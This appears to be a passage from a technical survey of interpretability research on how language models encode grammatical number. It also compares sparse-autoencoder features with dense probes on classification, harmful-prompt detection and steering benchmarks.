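Marks and colleagues labelled every feature in an 86-node circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. Some features detect the subject's number and generally promote matching verb forms. Others detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase and help move the subject's number to the end of that clause or phrase. The circuit for prepositional phrases, the type in the running example, shares over 85% of its features with the relative-clause circuit. The account is easy to follow but incomplete, since the 86 nodes have a faithfulness of only 0.21.

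### Small circuits of neurons

Newer results weaken the claim that agreement needs many more neurons than features. Yao and colleagues explained most of the agreement across prepositional phrases in Pythia-1B with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons act at the subject, the head moves the grammatical number to the last word before the verb, and eight neurons there adjust the verb forms. Swapping the circuit's activations between "The key" and "The keys" sentences moved the verb preference 83% of the way to the other sentence's preference. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 78% of the preference.

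Part of the difference probably comes from how each group defined a neuron. Yao and colleagues used the entries inside the MLP, just after its nonlinear step, while Marks and colleagues used the entries of the vectors that each part of a layer outputs. Yao and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which circuits of MLP neurons were as small as circuits of SAE features. They ranked their neurons with a less noisy form of attribution from *RelP* (2025), which had been tested on Marks and colleagues' agreement task. Their goal was also easier because their circuit covers one route through the network and leaves out the first layer's MLP.

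The circuit has limits too. If an adverb follows the noun, as in "The guard near the doctors often", swapping moves the preference only 42% of the way. The circuit also describes the model at only one point in training. Pythia-1B had learned agreement after about 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when half of the effect required an estimated 555 neurons at the subject. By the end of training, the estimate was 31 neurons and a different head carried most of the information, although accuracy had hardly changed.

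### Number features in other languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model has separate plural features for each language. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical property, they trained a probe and used attribution to find the 32 features that most influenced its prediction.

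Pairs of languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Both models showed this overlap, although Llama and the SAEs were trained mostly on English text.

Brinkmann and colleagues then switched off features and tested the probes again. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. The probes therefore rely mostly on a small set of features in many languages.

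These experiments measure an effect on probes, not on the model's choice of words. Each probe received the sum of all token vectors in a sentence, so it could detect that the sentence contained a plural without identifying the subject. Brinkmann and colleagues then changed number, gender and tense in translations by editing the shared features, which is better evidence that the model uses them.

Pairs of properties shared 14% of their multilingual features on average, but singular number and masculine gender shared 41%. Many languages express both in a single form, such as French "il", so editing the features for one may well affect the other.

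### From "keys" to "are" in Pythia-70M

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) give the most detailed account of number features. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP parts in each layer of Pythia-70M. Unlike the residual stream, these outputs show what each part contributes. They also trained SAEs on the model's initial vectors (layer 0) and on the vectors it uses to score possible next words.

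They found three kinds of plural feature. Each feature's code name gives its layer (counting from 0), the part of the layer, and the feature's index. In these names, "we" stands for the word vectors at layer 0.

| Kind of feature | Where it acts in the running example | Example |
|---|---|---|
| plural noun | "keys" | we:97, 0:mlp:134 |
| plural subject of the main clause | "cabinet" | 4:attn:429 |
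| generate a plural verb | "cabinet" | 5:attn:966 |

The number reaches the last word by two routes. On the direct route, attention carries it there from the subject. In sentences with a relative clause, setting 0:mlp:134 at a plural noun to its singular value moved 5:attn:966 at the last word 75% of the way to its own singular value. The longer route passes through the word right after the subject ("to" in the running example) and leads to 4:attn:429. This fits the other circuits, since Marks and colleagues found features at that position that detect the start of a phrase, and Yao and colleagues' main attention head reads from both the subject and the preposition.

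At the end of both routes, plural nouns affect the verb mainly by suppressing wu:3016, a feature that favours singular verbs by default. Features that promote plural verbs contribute less. One of them, wu:2871, also raises the scores of "sont" and "são", which mean "are" in French and Portuguese.

How the model finds the subject remains unexplained. An attention head compares a query vector at the last word with a key vector at each earlier word to determine which words it reads from. Solinsky and Pakhomov switched off 1,024 dictionary features of one query vector, one at a time. In 11.0% of cases, this cut the transfer of number by more than half. Switching off random directions did the same in 11.6% of cases, so the result didn't show that the features were important, and the researchers abandoned them.

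### Removing and adding the plural

Solinsky and Pakhomov measured the effect on the verb with 367 pairs of verb forms, such as "goes" and "go". A single pair could mislead, because an edit might make "are" more likely by making a phrase like "are going" more likely. Their score also penalises edits that change the total probability of verbs, which controls for off-target effects.

They removed the plural by setting a feature at the plural noun to its value at the singular noun of the same pair, and added the plural by doing the reverse. An edit's strength is the change it causes in the preference for singular verbs, divided by the difference in that preference between the two sentences. For example, if the preference is −2 after "The keys" and 3 after "The key", an edit that raises it from −2 to 0.5 has a strength of 2.5/5 = 0.5.

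The table gives the strengths for removing and adding the strongest layer-0 feature in three models. In the last column, the next verb has to agree with "dog".

| Model and feature | "The man in the park": remove / add | "The man that the dog sees": remove / add | "The man that the dog": remove / add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, we:97 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, we:533 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
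| Llama-3.1-8B, we:440 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

Every edit in the table shifted the verb as predicted, and the replacement values came from real sentences. This is good evidence that information along these directions affects the verb. A comparison with random edits of the same size at the noun would make the evidence stronger.

The strengths do not show how much of the number information each feature carries by itself. In Pythia-70M, eight layer-0 features had strengths of at least 0.2 for removing the plural in sentences like "The man in the park", and these strengths add up to 3.5. Overlapping directions can produce such a total because Solinsky and Pakhomov define a feature's value as the dot product of the vector and the feature's direction, so two similar directions pick up the same signal. Suppose plural nouns differ from singular ones by (1, 0), and two features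 have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Changing either feature from its plural value to its singular value moves the vector 64% of the way along the plural axis, so the two strengths add up to 1.28 although the nouns differ in only one property.

The account succeeds most clearly in explaining an error. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular, but Pythia-70M's predictions shift towards the plural. The feature 4:attn:429 is active throughout the relative clause whenever the subject of the main clause is plural, so it also promotes plural verbs where they don't belong. Removing it from the last word strengthened the preference for singular verbs and eliminated much of the error. An arbitrary change would be unlikely to improve the model's grammar like this.

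### Is the singular just the absence of the plural?

Nearly all the noun features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found have high values on plural nouns and low values on singular ones. They infer that the models mark only the plural, with the singular as the default. This resembles English spelling, where most plural nouns add "-s" to the singular.

One exception is that some singular noun features appeared in Pythia-70M on long sentences with relative clauses. Another is we:5548 in Llama, which has high values on singular nouns. Editing it had a strength of 0.32 in both directions.

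The difference in effect between removing and adding plural features is weaker evidence for the inference. If a later layer responds only when several plural features occur together, removing one will stop the response, but adding one to a singular noun won't trigger it. This could happen even if the network also marked the singular. In Llama, moreover, adding the plural was more effective than removing it.

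A better test compares singular nouns with words that are not nouns. If the singular is only a default, the number features should respond equally to both. Yao and colleagues ran this test on their ten subject neurons in Pythia-1B, using 447 pairs of nouns and 144 other words. The neuron with the strongest response averaged 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on the other words. The other nine neurons showed the same pattern.

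At the verb, however, singular and plural each have their own markers. Two of Yao and colleagues' neurons promote singular verbs, and the stronger one averages 1.67 after singular subjects and −0.05 after plural ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov's wu:3016 is also a singular feature, and suppressing it was the most important step in choosing a plural verb. The evidence therefore supports plural-only marking on nouns, but not along the whole path from noun to verb.

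The repeat experiments in Gemma and Llama cover only layer 0. Solinsky and Pakhomov's quick gradient-based search missed important features in these models, so they tested every layer-0 feature directly, 16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama. The tests confirmed that plural marking on nouns affects the verb in these larger models, but they don't show whether information about number takes the same two routes.

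### Plural features that do not affect the verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov report that Pythia-70M has more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb. The extra features may help the model with other tasks, such as choosing between "this" and "these" or tracking what "they" refers to. They may also be by-products of how the SAE divided the representation.

Some features affect the verb in only one direction. In Gemma, removing we:18 from plural nouns had a strength of 0.34 in sentences like "The man that the dog sees", while adding it to singular nouns had a strength of 0.03. A researcher who tested only the addition would have dismissed the feature.

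The plural features that affect the verb are often specific to certain meanings. In Pythia-70M, we:108 is most active on words for people and organisations, such as "women" and "companies", and we:1173 on words for objects, such as "locks" and "boxes". Other features look like duplicates. For instance, 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829 had almost the same effects on every later feature, and Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that the SAE split one feature in two.

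The effect of editing a feature can also be misleading. Raising 4:mlp:961 at the last word strongly promoted plural verbs, so the feature seemed to be part of the mechanism. But in unedited sentences such as "The man that the dogs see", its value follows the number of "dogs", while the next verb has to agree with "man". The model therefore does not use this feature to make the main verb agree. The edit worked by creating a state that does not normally occur in such sentences, like the misleading swaps in networks with dormant pathways. Solinsky and Pakhomov now also require a feature's ordinary values to separate sentences that need a plural verb from those that need a singular one.

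## Probes and dictionaries compared on the same tasks

A researcher with labelled examples can train a dense probe, which reads the full representation, or a sparse probe, which reads only a few dictionary features. The sparse probe can't use information that the SAE failed to reconstruct, but it might perform better when good labels are hard to get. If the dictionary already contains a feature for plural nouns, a probe that reads this feature has little left to learn and is less likely to overfit the training data.

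### Prediction from scarce or unreliable data

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 datasets. The task in each dataset is to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a sentence is grammatical. All probes in the main experiments use the last token's vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

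To build a sparse probe, the researchers ranked the features by the difference between their average activations on "yes" and "no" examples. They kept the top 16 or 128 and used them to train a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability). The baselines were a logistic regression on the full vector and four other standard classifiers, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network. The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, which is 0.5 for guessing.

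Picking the best of many sparse probes by their test scores would have exaggerated their value, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose methods using only validation data. They chose first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and sparse probes together, and measured the chosen method's test score each time.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure chose a sparse probe on 14 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The harder conditions were:

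- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** between 5% and 95% "yes" examples.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- **Shifted inputs:** eight datasets whose test texts differ systematically from the training texts, for example because they are in another language.

Sparse probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. Label noise and shifted inputs make validation data unreliable, so for those conditions the researchers compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression. The sparse probe was no better under label noise and often worse on shifted inputs.

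One shifted task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. The feature matched its description on the training data but represented something narrower than the researchers wanted.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which slightly favours the dense probes; a property might have a clean dictionary feature at another layer. They point out that even a dictionary of the network's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

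### A better baseline for whole texts

A probe that reads only the last token may miss a property of the whole text. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for sparse probes after taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, a method called max pooling. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, sparse probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% without pooling.

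Max pooling works badly on the neurons of the full representation, so it is a weak baseline. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Taking the highest value of each neuron gives (1, 1), which matches neither token. A probe along (1, 1) gives 2 for the pooled vector but 0 for each token.

A fairer dense probe learns which tokens to read:

$$\mathrm{score} = \sum_t s_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(h_1 \cdot q,\ h_2 \cdot q,\ \dots)$$

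Here $h_t$ is the vector of token $t$, the learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token receives, and $v$ is used to predict the property. Adding this baseline reduced the sparse probes' share of wins to 8.7%. The three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins among 46 datasets, so the comparison depends on a handful of datasets. The paper, however, describes a sample of 60.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion about SAEs. They used Gemma 2 models to detect harmful prompts, toxic comments and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each text, they added up each feature's activations over all tokens and recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on these values reached a macro-F1 above 0.8 and outperformed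 both a probe on the last token's vector and a classifier based on weighted word counts.

The SAE classifier had information from the whole text and from context. Neither baseline had both, because the last-token probe had only one vector and the word counts contained no context. A similar difference produced much of the apparent advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' pooling experiment. But this difference may not explain the whole disagreement, since Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the two studies also differ in their data, feature selection and classifiers. Reducing activations to ones and zeros is an unlikely explanation, because it did not significantly help the sparse probes when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

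### Harmful requests in new disguises

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test that was closer to Gallifant and colleagues' subject and used stronger baselines. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks not used in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

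Dense probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A single dictionary feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original vector. This probe did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information, and selecting only a few features was not the whole problem.

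The dictionary may still describe the model accurately despite these results. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case a dense probe succeeds by combining many weaker clues. They still gave SAE research a lower priority, because they thought a large step forward in interpretability should have made it easier to find tasks where SAEs do better.

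### Better scores on the wrong measures

Researchers usually try to improve SAEs by getting better reconstruction from a given number of active features. *SAEBench* (2025) adds tests of practical uses of the features, including sparse probing, removing misleading correlations from a classifier and making a model forget selected knowledge. It also measures feature absorption. Newer designs reconstruct representations better than older ones, but they are not consistently better on most of the practical tests.

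Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar result when they compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Sparse probes built on newer designs did slightly better under standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant. Progress on specific defects has been clearer. Smith and colleagues, for example, credit Matryoshka SAEs with substantially reducing absorption.

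### Steering towards a topic

Steering tests whether changing features produces the desired text. *AxBench* (2025) asks a model to follow ordinary instructions while a steering method pushes it towards a concept, such as baseball. A second language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluent English, following the instruction and including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them gives a score of 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5.

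Telling the model to include the concept worked better than the other methods. Steering with SAEs was less effective than several simple baselines.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this test underestimated SAEs. *AxBench* had relied on automatic feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of dictionary features, and used the same steering strength for every feature. Jørgensen and Hansen changed both:

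1. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics.
2. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well this share predicted each tag.
3. They discarded rare tags and features with little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches.
4. For each match, they chose the steering strength separately from values between 100 and 575.

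Steering Gemma-2-9B with features chosen this way came close to *AxBench*'s score for LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, and matched LoRA on some forums. Checking a feature's effect on the output contributed little, so features that predicted a tag well usually also steered the model towards it.

The gain came from choosing better features as well as from giving them better labels. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their old Neuronpedia descriptions. But keeping only the best matches excludes tags that lack a good feature, and a linguist who wants to change tense may find that the dictionary has no good feature for it.

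The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, because LoRA's score came from the original *AxBench* concepts. Prompting improved with the new tags too, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have as well. Prompting remained ahead of SAE steering throughout. The study shifts the explanation for the earlier failure toward feature selection and away from the dictionaries themselves.

### Steering towards a language

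*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a method can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score is the harmonic mean of how often the answers are in the right language and how relevant they are to the questions.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| difference of means in the full representation | 84.5 |
| neurons specific to a language | 80.1 |
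| instruction in English | 67.7 |
| instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| direction of a linear probe | 48.6 |
| difference of means in SAE features | 42.3 |
| linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 |
| principal components | 15.1 |

Linear probes identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, but their directions also steered poorly, little better than the SAE features. Linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference of means for correlations between neurons, did even worse. These results fit the earlier finding that the best direction for reading a property can be a poor one for editing it. However, the discriminant analysis used only 100,000 tokens per language, compared with 10 million for the plain difference of means.

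The gap between 84.5 and 42.3 looks like a clear verdict on dictionaries, but the two methods are more alike than their scores suggest. The SAE version keeps the reconstruction error, so its edit reduces to adding one fixed vector to the representation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\Delta_z}{\|\Delta_z\|}$$

$\Delta_z$ is the difference between the average feature activations for the two languages, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Since every representation is its reconstruction plus an error, the ordinary difference of means $d$ is

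$$d = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\Delta_z + \Delta_{\mathrm{error}}$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{error}}$ is the difference between the average errors. At the same layer and with the same data, the SAE direction therefore lacks only what the SAE systematically fails to reconstruct. That could be a lot for languages that were rare in the SAE's training text. In Japanese, the SAE method scored 10.0 and the direct one 84.6, whereas in Chinese the scores were 85.4 and 97.6.

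But the two methods used different layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that layer 20 was selected for the direct method and layer 25 for the SAE, with SAEs available only for layers 4, 12, 18, 20 and 25. The edits also differ in length at the same $\alpha$, because the SAE method sets the length before decoding. A comparison at layer 20 with edits of equal length would show how much of the gap comes from the dictionary.

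### Known variables in a sentence

Researchers can also judge an SAE's dictionary by comparing it with a good one built using labels. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model's attention heads detect the repeated name and then copy the other one.

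Three attributes describe each sentence: the correct answer, the repeated name and which of the two comes first. The supervised dictionary has one vector for every value of every attribute. The vector for the answer "Mary" is

$$u_{\mathrm{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

where $a$ is the output of an attention head and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sentences. If all sentences average (1, 1) and those with the answer "Mary" average (3, 1), the vector is (2, 0). The overall average plus one vector for each attribute should then approximate the head's output. To change the answer from "Mary" to "John", the researcher subtracts one vector and adds the other.

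Makelov and colleagues compared this dictionary with SAEs in three ways. They replaced the heads' outputs with reconstructions and measured how much of GPT-2's preference for the right name remained. They edited attributes by changing a few features. Finally, they checked whether the features' descriptions matched their effects.

The results are more favourable to SAEs than those of the prediction studies. The dictionaries contained interpretable features for the task, and Gated and TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary in separating and editing the attributes. But the SAEs that edited about as well as the supervised dictionary were trained on sentences of this one type, not on general text. Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs tend to split what seems to be one concept into many features.

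A researcher could try the same method on agreement sentences, with the grammatical number of the subject and of the attractor as attributes. An SAE trained only on such sentences might learn cleaner features than a general dictionary, but it would lose much of the advantage of reusing one dictionary for many questions.

### New combinations of familiar properties

A probe can also fail when familiar properties appear together for the first time. Suppose a network with two neurons stores plural as (1, 0), animate as (0, 1) and capitalised as (−2, −1).

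| Word | Properties | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | plural, animate | (1, 1) |
| Dog | animate, capitalised | (−2, 0) |
| Keys | plural, capitalised | (−1, −1) |
| key | none of the three | (0, 0) |

If the training data contain only "dogs" and "Dog", the difference of means is (3, 1). Along this direction, "dogs" scores 4 and "Dog" scores −6, so the dividing line is at −1. Because "Keys" scores −4, the probe wrongly classifies it as singular.

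More data would correct this error, but no linear probe can classify all four words correctly. The vector for "key" lies exactly halfway between those for "dogs" and "Keys", so its score is always halfway between theirs. If both plural words score above the dividing line, "key" does too, and the probe labels it plural. A linear probe therefore cannot always read a property, even though the network stores every property as a direction.

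Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that this problem is likely under superposition. They estimate that if 100 of a million properties are active at once, a linear method would need about 20,000 dimensions to read them, while a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity would need about 920. A typical representation has 4,096 dimensions, which would be enough only for the nonlinear method.

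The nonlinear method they recommend is classical sparse coding. For each vector $h$, it searches for the activations $z$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions. In the example, (−1, −1) can come from at most two of the three arrows in only one way, as one "plural" plus one "capitalised". An SAE encoder instead computes the activations in a single step, with weights that reflect the combinations in its training data.

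Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data, withholding certain combinations of properties from training. Sparse coding with the true directions reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 properties. When sparse coding had to learn the directions, it still beat a linear probe on data with up to 500 properties (92% against 83% at best), but it lost this advantage as the number of properties grew. SAE features had no consistent advantage over a linear probe at any size.

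Replacing only the SAE's encoder with sparse coding did not help, because many of the SAE's directions were wrong. Fixing the problem therefore requires better methods for learning large dictionaries, and no such methods exist yet.

The researchers also compared the methods on eight text-classification datasets from *SAEBench*:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| full representation | 92.2% | 95.6% |
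| SAE features | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 92.4% | 95.8% |

Sparse coding was more accurate than the SAE features on all eight datasets in Gemma, but its lead over the dense probe was under 0.2 percentage points in both models. None of these datasets withholds combinations, so sparse coding remains untested on real language in the situation it was designed for.

### How much carries over to grammar

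Very little of this evidence concerns grammar directly.

| Comparison | What it tests | Linguistic content |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 kinds of text classification | includes grammaticality and logical entailment |
| Smith and colleagues | harmful intent | none |
| Gallifant and colleagues | jailbreaks, harmful prompts, toxicity | none |
| *AxBench*, Jørgensen and Hansen | steering towards concepts and topics | none specific to grammar |
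| *CLaS-Bench* | language of the answer | language identity, not grammar |
| Makelov and colleagues | which of two names occurs once | tracking names in a sentence |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | artificial properties, text classification | language identification, no grammar |

In the one direct comparison on parts of speech, by Bondielli and colleagues, the dense probe was 4 points more accurate than the probe on SAE features, which agrees with the prediction studies. It is reasonable to expect dense probes to be more accurate on other grammatical labels too, especially in English, where treebanks provide plenty of training data.

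Some of the difficulties with whole texts do not arise in grammatical tasks. A treebank marks which words are plural nouns, so the researcher knows which token to read and does not need pooling. The failures on shifted inputs are more relevant. A plural feature could miss "children" just as the "living room" feature missed French, and a test set with the same common nouns as the training set would not reveal the failure.

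The steering benchmarks apply less well to agreement experiments. They give high scores to long, fluent answers about a concept, while an agreement experiment changes one value at one token and measures the effect on the next verb. Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction from its effect on the output, is the more relevant comparison for such experiments. *CLaS-Bench* cites a 2025 benchmark, MIB, in which this method recovered causal variables better than SAE features did.

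### Finding things without knowing what to look for

Accuracy on a known label is arguably the wrong test for dictionary learning, which can work without labels. Kantamneni et al. and Smith et al. both found dictionary features useful for exposing spurious cues, which are accidental patterns that let a probe succeed for the wrong reason.

One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets contains texts labelled as written by a person or by ChatGPT. A single feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Smith and colleagues also found that closing brackets and other formatting distinguished their harmful prompts from the harmless ones. They removed these differences before comparing the probes. This may have helped the dense probes, which could otherwise have learned the same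 cues.

Dense probes can expose such cues too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, but they did this after the SAE had revealed the problem. A dense probe also combines everything it uses into one direction, so a strong cue can hide a weaker one, while a sparse probe lists its features separately. Neither study measured how quickly people find an unknown cue with each method, which would be the fairest test of this advantage.

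The example most relevant to linguistics involves CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it didn't match the label looked ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. In an earlier check, native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels, so some of the apparent labelling errors may be mistakes by the language models.

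On the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature agreed with the language models much more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the feature must have done worse on those with undisputed labels. It had less opportunity to learn either the annotators' mistakes or the grammar reflected in their correct judgements. Logistic regression also flagged sentences that really were mislabelled.

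Feature descriptions can mislead when used for discovery. One feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". A feature can also match a label by chance, which happens even in dictionaries of random directions.

The best example of using a dictionary to discover a grammatical feature is the Pythia-70M feature for a plural main subject, which explained some of the model's agreement errors in relative clauses. A researcher could have trained a probe for the same property, but only after thinking of it. Most other searches for grammatical features started from treebank tags, minimal pairs or lists of tenses, so they made little use of dictionaries to find distinctions that nobody had labelled.
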